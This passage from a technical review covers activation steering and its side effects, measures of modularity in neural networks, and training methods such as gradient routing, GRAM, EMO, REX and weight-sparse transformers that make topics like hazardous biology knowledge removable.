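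Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to close the gap by imitating what a prompt does to the activations. They ran a model on the same reply with and without an instruction and compared the activations at each token. The instruction changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their replacement therefore lets the strength depend on the activation:

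$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w\cdot h + b)\,v.$$

The vector $w$ and the number $b$ come from training. The method does nothing when $w \cdot h + b$ is negative, much as changing a neuron's output weights has no effect when the neuron is inactive. The best versions compared favorably with prompting on AxBench.

AxBench checks only relevance and fluency as side effects, so a high score there doesn't show that a method leaves other abilities intact. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and safety. No activation steering method, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, expressed the target more strongly than prompting without also causing greater side effects overall. On the larger model, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's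 method that acts in every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but lowered the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale.

Side effects generally grew along with the target effect as the researchers increased the steering strength. Learned vectors usually offered a better trade-off between the two than difference-of-means vectors. When prompted in languages other than English, the steered models often still expressed the target, but their replies were less relevant and less fluent than in English.

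Steering still has one advantage over prompting, an adjustable strength that an engineer can raise until the target behavior is as pronounced as needed. On this evidence, an engineer should try a prompt first and steer only if the prompt doesn't produce enough of the target behavior. Prompts have side effects too, so the engineer should test both against the same list of protected behaviors.

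## Measuring modularity and training networks to have it

All the edits so far were made to networks that had already been trained, and such a network may not allow the edit an engineer wants. It would help to measure how separate a network's parts are before trying to edit them, or to train the network so that its parts are separate.

### Wiring and function

"Modular" can describe a network's wiring or its functions. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes structural modularity as dense connections within groups of neurons and sparse connections between groups. Functional modularity means that removing or changing different parts has different, separate effects on behavior. Surgical edits require functional modularity, which is close to Hausman and Woodward's modularity but applies to behaviors instead of equations.

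A network can have either kind without the other. Suppose that two large groups of neurons have no connections between them, that one group outputs the number $u$ and the other outputs $v$, and that two behaviors are

$$B_1 = u + v, \qquad B_2 = u - v.$$

The wiring is almost perfectly modular, but any change to either group's output changes both behaviors. Now take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

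$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad B_1 = h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1, \quad B_2 = h_1 - h_2 = 2x_2.$$

Here every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and zeroing either neuron generally disturbs both behaviors. But adding $(1, 1)$ to the two neurons raises $B_1$ by 2 and leaves $B_2$ unchanged, so the functions are separated by direction rather than by neuron.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) studied the first kind of mismatch in a hand-built example. Three measures of functional modularity all rose as the wiring became more modular. But a network with fairly high structural modularity could still have almost no functional modularity. Only very sparse connections between the sub-networks ensured functional modularity.

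The second mismatch is more relevant to language models. In most transformers, single neurons respond to mixtures of features, so studying them one at a time reveals little specialization. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) therefore looks for other ways to divide a network. It uses ablation to check whether a proposed division is real, because two functions can activate different neurons without depending on separable ones.

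### Clustering the weights

The oldest of the three main measures treats the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the size of the weight between two neurons is the strength of their link. An algorithm divides the neurons into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ and tries to make the normalized cut small. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the formula:

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \overline{X_i})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

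The numerator is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$. The denominator is the sum of each group neuron's total link strength, so it includes every internal link twice.

In the first example above, suppose that the first group includes the output for $B_1$ and the second includes the output for $B_2$. Suppose also that the links inside each group have a total strength of 49, and that the two links between the groups have a strength of 1 each. Each group then has a volume of $2 \times 49 + 2 = 100$, and the n-cut is $\tfrac12(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02$. An arbitrary division into halves would cut about half of the total strength and score about 0.5. The network is therefore highly modular by this measure, even though no edit to one group can change only one behavior.

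*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) used this measure and reached the conclusion in its title. Having a few large weights and many small ones might alone produce a low n-cut, so *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights it had shuffled within each layer. The trained networks were often easier to divide than their shuffled copies.

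These networks were small and mostly classified images, and a good clustering score has not proved very useful for editing a network's behavior. Golechha and colleagues (2025) added a term to the training loss that rewards clusters for not interacting. According to Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the term made circuits smaller but did not increase task specialization.

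### Masks and weight components

Researchers can also look for modules by starting from a behavior instead of the wiring. They freeze the trained network's weights and train an on-off switch for each one, looking for a small subset of weights that can still do one subtask. These switches form a mask, and if the masks for two subtasks overlap, the subtasks share weights. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) introduced this method and found that common networks often did not reuse the same weights when they had to perform the same function twice.

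Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied a similar method to language models trained on Python code. They put switches $m_i$ on individual neurons and channels, fixed the switched-off ones at their average activation, and minimized a combination of the model's error on a task and the size of the circuit:

$$L_{\text{task}}(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

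Researchers compared two transformers that were equally good at predicting code, an ordinary one and one trained to have mostly zero weights. They used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. The circuits that reached a given accuracy were about 16 times as large in the ordinary transformer.

A mask shows which parts of a network are enough for a task but not whether those parts also do other things, which matters more to anyone who plans to change them.

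The third measure divides the weights themselves into components that add up to the original matrix. Two methods from 2025, APD and SPD, look for simple components of which only a few matter on any one input. The second example shows what such a method should find. Its first layer has no zero weights, but it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

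Deleting the first component sets $B_1$ to zero and leaves $B_2$ at $2x_2$. Neither clustering nor a mask over whole neurons would reveal this, since each component spans both neurons.

Finding such components in ordinary language models remains an open problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have an explanation that holds up. In transformers whose weights are mostly zero, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did. This was not true of the dense models tested, including Pythia-70m, because one weight in a dense model can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The stated hope is to extend the method to dense models once someone finds a better way to divide up their weights.

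### Why no definition has won

The three measures define a network's parts differently. Clustering groups neurons, a mask selects weights or neurons, and a decomposition produces components that may involve every neuron in a layer. Any score also depends on how finely a researcher divides the network. If the whole network counts as one module, for example, no links cross between modules and the score is perfect.

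Measuring connections can also count links that carry no signal, because the graph leaves out the neurons' biases, and a bias can keep a neuron switched off on every input. Measuring how much the activations of two groups have in common can make separate mechanisms look connected. Suppose a network counts umbrellas and puddles in photographs with two entirely separate mechanisms. Their outputs will still be strongly correlated, because umbrellas and puddles tend to appear together. Only intervening on one mechanism would show that it has no effect on the other.

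Interventions come closest to measuring what an editor wants to know, but their results depend on the behaviors, inputs and replacement values that the researcher chooses. Modularity also has no natural threshold. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) says that a system "might be considered *modular*" if its functional specialization is very pronounced, but does not specify how pronounced. A definition that suits studying brains or compressing models may therefore be of little use for editing, and researchers have had no strong reason to settle on a single definition.

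### Sending updates to chosen parameters

Instead of searching a finished network for modules, a developer can decide where the modules will be before training starts. Ordinary training adjusts every weight $\theta_j$ in response to every piece of text $z$. Gradient routing adds a mask that depends on the text:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

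Here $L$ is the model's error and $\eta$ is the step size. If $m_j(z)$ is 0 for all texts about viruses, weight $j$ never changes in response to them. A developer can let such texts update only a reserved group of weights and delete the group after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*, though they applied the masks to gradients at a few layers' activations instead of directly to the weights. Their most useful finding was an effect they call absorption. In a model with 303 million weights, they sent the updates for the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They propose that once the reserved part handles a topic, it also helps with related text, so the rest of the network makes smaller errors on that text and is pushed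 less to learn the topic.

Absorption matters because nobody can label every relevant document. Data filtering, the alternative, leaves labeled documents out of training, but the model still learns from the relevant ones that nobody labeled. In tests on children's stories with a 28-million-weight model, gradient routing removed a topic better than filtering whenever some of the stories lacked labels. Gradient routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers had routed.

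In their largest test, with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not a surgical edit. After they briefly trained the model on web text to repair it and tried to teach the biology back with two examples, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on biology texts and 0.03 above on web text. The finished edit was therefore fairly selective, but it included further training after the deletion.

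The same paper also separated two tendencies of an agent, which moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The researchers could see which of the two it reached in only some episodes, and they used those episodes to train one module to seek diamonds and another to seek ghosts. With only the diamond module active, the agent went for diamonds even where the researchers couldn't observe it. When 5% of the squares were observed, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. The grid is a very simple environment, and removing a module works only if the rest of the network can still act sensibly.

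### Selective masking and removable modules

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the deletion less harmful. They masked the weights' gradients directly. During training, they also set the reserved weights to zero on some of the text the model was meant to keep, so that the rest of the network had to learn to work without them.

They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, at any given level of general knowledge. The method set the model back as much as losing 5% of the training compute. The removal was also hard to reverse. Relearning biology took 350 steps of further training, as many as for a model that was never trained on articles about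 biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on the unwanted topic, needed only 50.

They measured how much knowledge ended up in the wrong place in a bilingual model. The model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish, and after deletion its Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens. Less than 1% of the knowledge had leaked, and the share was lower in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

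Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP for each topic next to the main one in every layer:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

The main block $E_1$ is always on, and the switch $m_i$ turns the module for topic $i$ on or off. Training on a text about a topic always updates that topic's module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. On general text, training sometimes turns on a random module so that the model works equally well with or without it.

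They measured each result as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a model with 26 million weights trained on children's stories, this fraction was 0.94 for general stories and 0.95 for topics whose module was on. For one switched-off topic, stories about deadlines, it was 0.61. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65, so 0.61 is consistent with removal. Both scores are this high because predicting such a story mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

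A GRAM model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp again came close to data filtering, with one training run instead of five. When half of the training data had no labels, the figure for removed topics was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. The modules also worked in combination, although training had never turned them all on together. The strength of the edit is adjustable too, since raising a module's contribution gradually from 0 to 1 brought back its topic and left general performance unchanged.

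Their largest model had 5 billion weights. Removal became more complete as the models grew, which they think is because more of a large model's knowledge of a topic is specific to that topic. But they ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and the largest gave an anomalous score on the topic it was supposed to keep. They also tested the models before any training as an assistant, and that training might weaken the separation. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any of its production models.

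### Experts as modules

Many large language models already contain parts that look like modules. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many small MLPs, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

The weights $g_i(x)$ come from the router's scores. If one expert handled medicine and another handled law, an engineer could remove the medical one.

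Ordinary training doesn't produce such a tidy division. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of six models by how much they contributed on different kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code, and took the top 6.25% for each kind. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15–24%. So the models do have specialized neurons, but they are in experts that are also used for other subjects. For a typical subject, 13–23% of the experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons that only that subject used. Removing those experts would take away much of the model's ability in that subject and some of its ability in several others. Editing selected neurons across many experts might be cleaner, though the paper mainly uses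 the ranking to shrink models.

Two recent methods try to make experts more separable. The first, *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), makes all the tokens of a document choose from the same limited pool of experts during pretraining. It doesn't label documents by subject, but a document usually has one subject, so experts that work on similar documents come to form groups. In EMO, tokens that used similar experts shared a subject, such as health or US politics, whereas in an ordinary mixture of experts they shared grammatical features, such as being prepositions or definite articles.

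They trained a model with 14 billion weights, of which 1 billion are active for each token. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, and when they kept an eighth, it fell by about 3. An ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. With all its experts, the new model was slightly worse than an ordinary one on four of the five sets of tests, scoring 57.9 against 59.7 on questions that require written answers and 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics, although the paper describes the two as matching.

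These results show that a small group of experts is enough to handle a subject, but not that removing the group would leave other subjects unharmed, which a surgical edit requires. Wang and colleagues suggest removing experts for gambling or adult content from products for children, but leave this for later work.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, did test removal, and on models that had already gone through pretraining. Their method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts in four steps:

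1. In each layer, it copies the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with general text, and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the copies only on hazardous text and the original experts only on general text, while teaching the router to send each kind of text to the right place.
3. It deletes the copies.
4. It applies a light version of RMU to clean up what remains in the original experts.

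The largest model had 35 billion weights, far more than any model in the other removal tests. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the six combinations of model and subject. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

| | WMDP | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5, biology** | | | |
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
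| REX, new experts attached | 80.8 | 80.1 | 83.4 |
| REX, new experts removed | 32.4 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| **Gemma 4, cybersecurity** | | | |
| Original model | 50.8 | 74.3 | 71.4 |
| REX, new experts attached | 38.9 | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| REX, new experts removed | 29.4 | 71.9 | 53.6 |

Removing the experts from Qwen3.5 eliminated nearly all of its hazardous biology knowledge and lowered its MMLU score by 2.9 points. The whole procedure lowered the score by 5.2 points. When biology was the target, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the MMLU decrease, although they make up only 15% of the questions. That loss is a collateral effect only if the developer wanted to protect ordinary biology knowledge.

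The result for Gemma is much less surgical. Removing its cybersecurity experts lowered the mathematics score by 9.5 points, as much as it lowered the score on hazardous knowledge. This was the worst case, but the median change across 48 comparisons on general tests was 0.6 points.

In a control experiment on a third model, Intern-S2, the choice of experts mattered. Before the cleanup, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. But 64.3% is still far above guessing, and the cleanup lowered the score to 29.6%, so much of the removal in this model came from ordinary unlearning rather than the deletion.

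Jin and colleagues also report that the removal survives further training better than removal by nine unlearning methods. After training on 250 million tokens, Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on biology with REX and 76.0% with the best alternative. However, they reattached the new experts before this training and deleted them again afterwards, so that the experts could absorb whatever hazardous knowledge came back. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the released version doesn't have the experts, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly that person could restore the knowledge.

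### Mostly zero weights

Removable modules separate broad subjects, but Gao and colleagues wanted a much finer separation, down to individual neurons and connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

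The resulting circuits can be small enough to draw in full. To close a string with the right quotation mark, one model uses two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. The attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, but performance fell severely when they fixed only the circuit.

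That makes the circuits good targets for edits, but the experiments didn't measure what else would change. The parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network and use 9 of them for this task. The other 32 might serve other behaviors. In a circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested, six channels have 283 connections, so an edit there would carry more risk.

An engineer who understands a circuit can at least predict some of its behavior. The nesting circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, which suggests that a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, and they also did so in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

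Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They doubt that the method will ever produce a frontier model. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. Changing the quote type in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model much more likely to use a single quote. A second edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

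### Does ordinary training favor modules?

One argument that training should produce modularity is based on changing tasks. If a system's goals keep changing but are made of the same subgoals, a modular system can adapt by altering one part, while a tangled one has to relearn nearly everything. Human goals seem to change this way. Lange and Kording describe them as compositional and dependent on context, and note that most things people deal with interact with only a few others. Training on human writing should expose a model to the same structure.

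But the usual way of training language models removes much of this pressure. The goal, predicting the next token, never changes, and each training step mixes text on many subjects. The model never has to switch from one task to another, so training doesn't penalize solutions that would be hard to adapt.

The argument from reuse is that a network with limited capacity should learn a common operation once and use it everywhere. The mask experiments from 2020 count against this, at least for small networks, which often learned the same function twice. An editor is better off with duplicates than with a shared component. If fifty behaviors use the same component to copy names, that component may be a good module, but changing it will affect all fifty.

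Superposition, by contrast, makes networks less modular, because keeping features apart would use capacity that the network could spend on more features. Gao and colleagues found that, in models with the same total number of weights, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved both, so some of the entanglement may come from limited capacity.

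General skills that every subject needs, such as grammar, are an even more basic obstacle. Roland and colleagues tested an earlier design, DEMix, which gives each subject its own expert and has no common block. It did poorly when some subjects had little text, because each expert had to learn the basics of language from its own small supply. GRAM avoids this with a main block that is always on, and EMO keeps one expert active for every token. Removing a module does not remove the skills in these shared parts.

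The case against modularity seems stronger for fine-grained modularity than for broad subjects. Making nearly every connection separate takes at least a hundred times as much compute, while keeping virology apart from everything else takes a few percent more. EMO got its groups of experts using only document boundaries. If modular solutions were much worse at predicting text, such light constraints should have hurt the models more than they did. At the level of subjects, ordinary training probably neither favors modularity nor works strongly against it, so developers can largely choose whether a model is modular.
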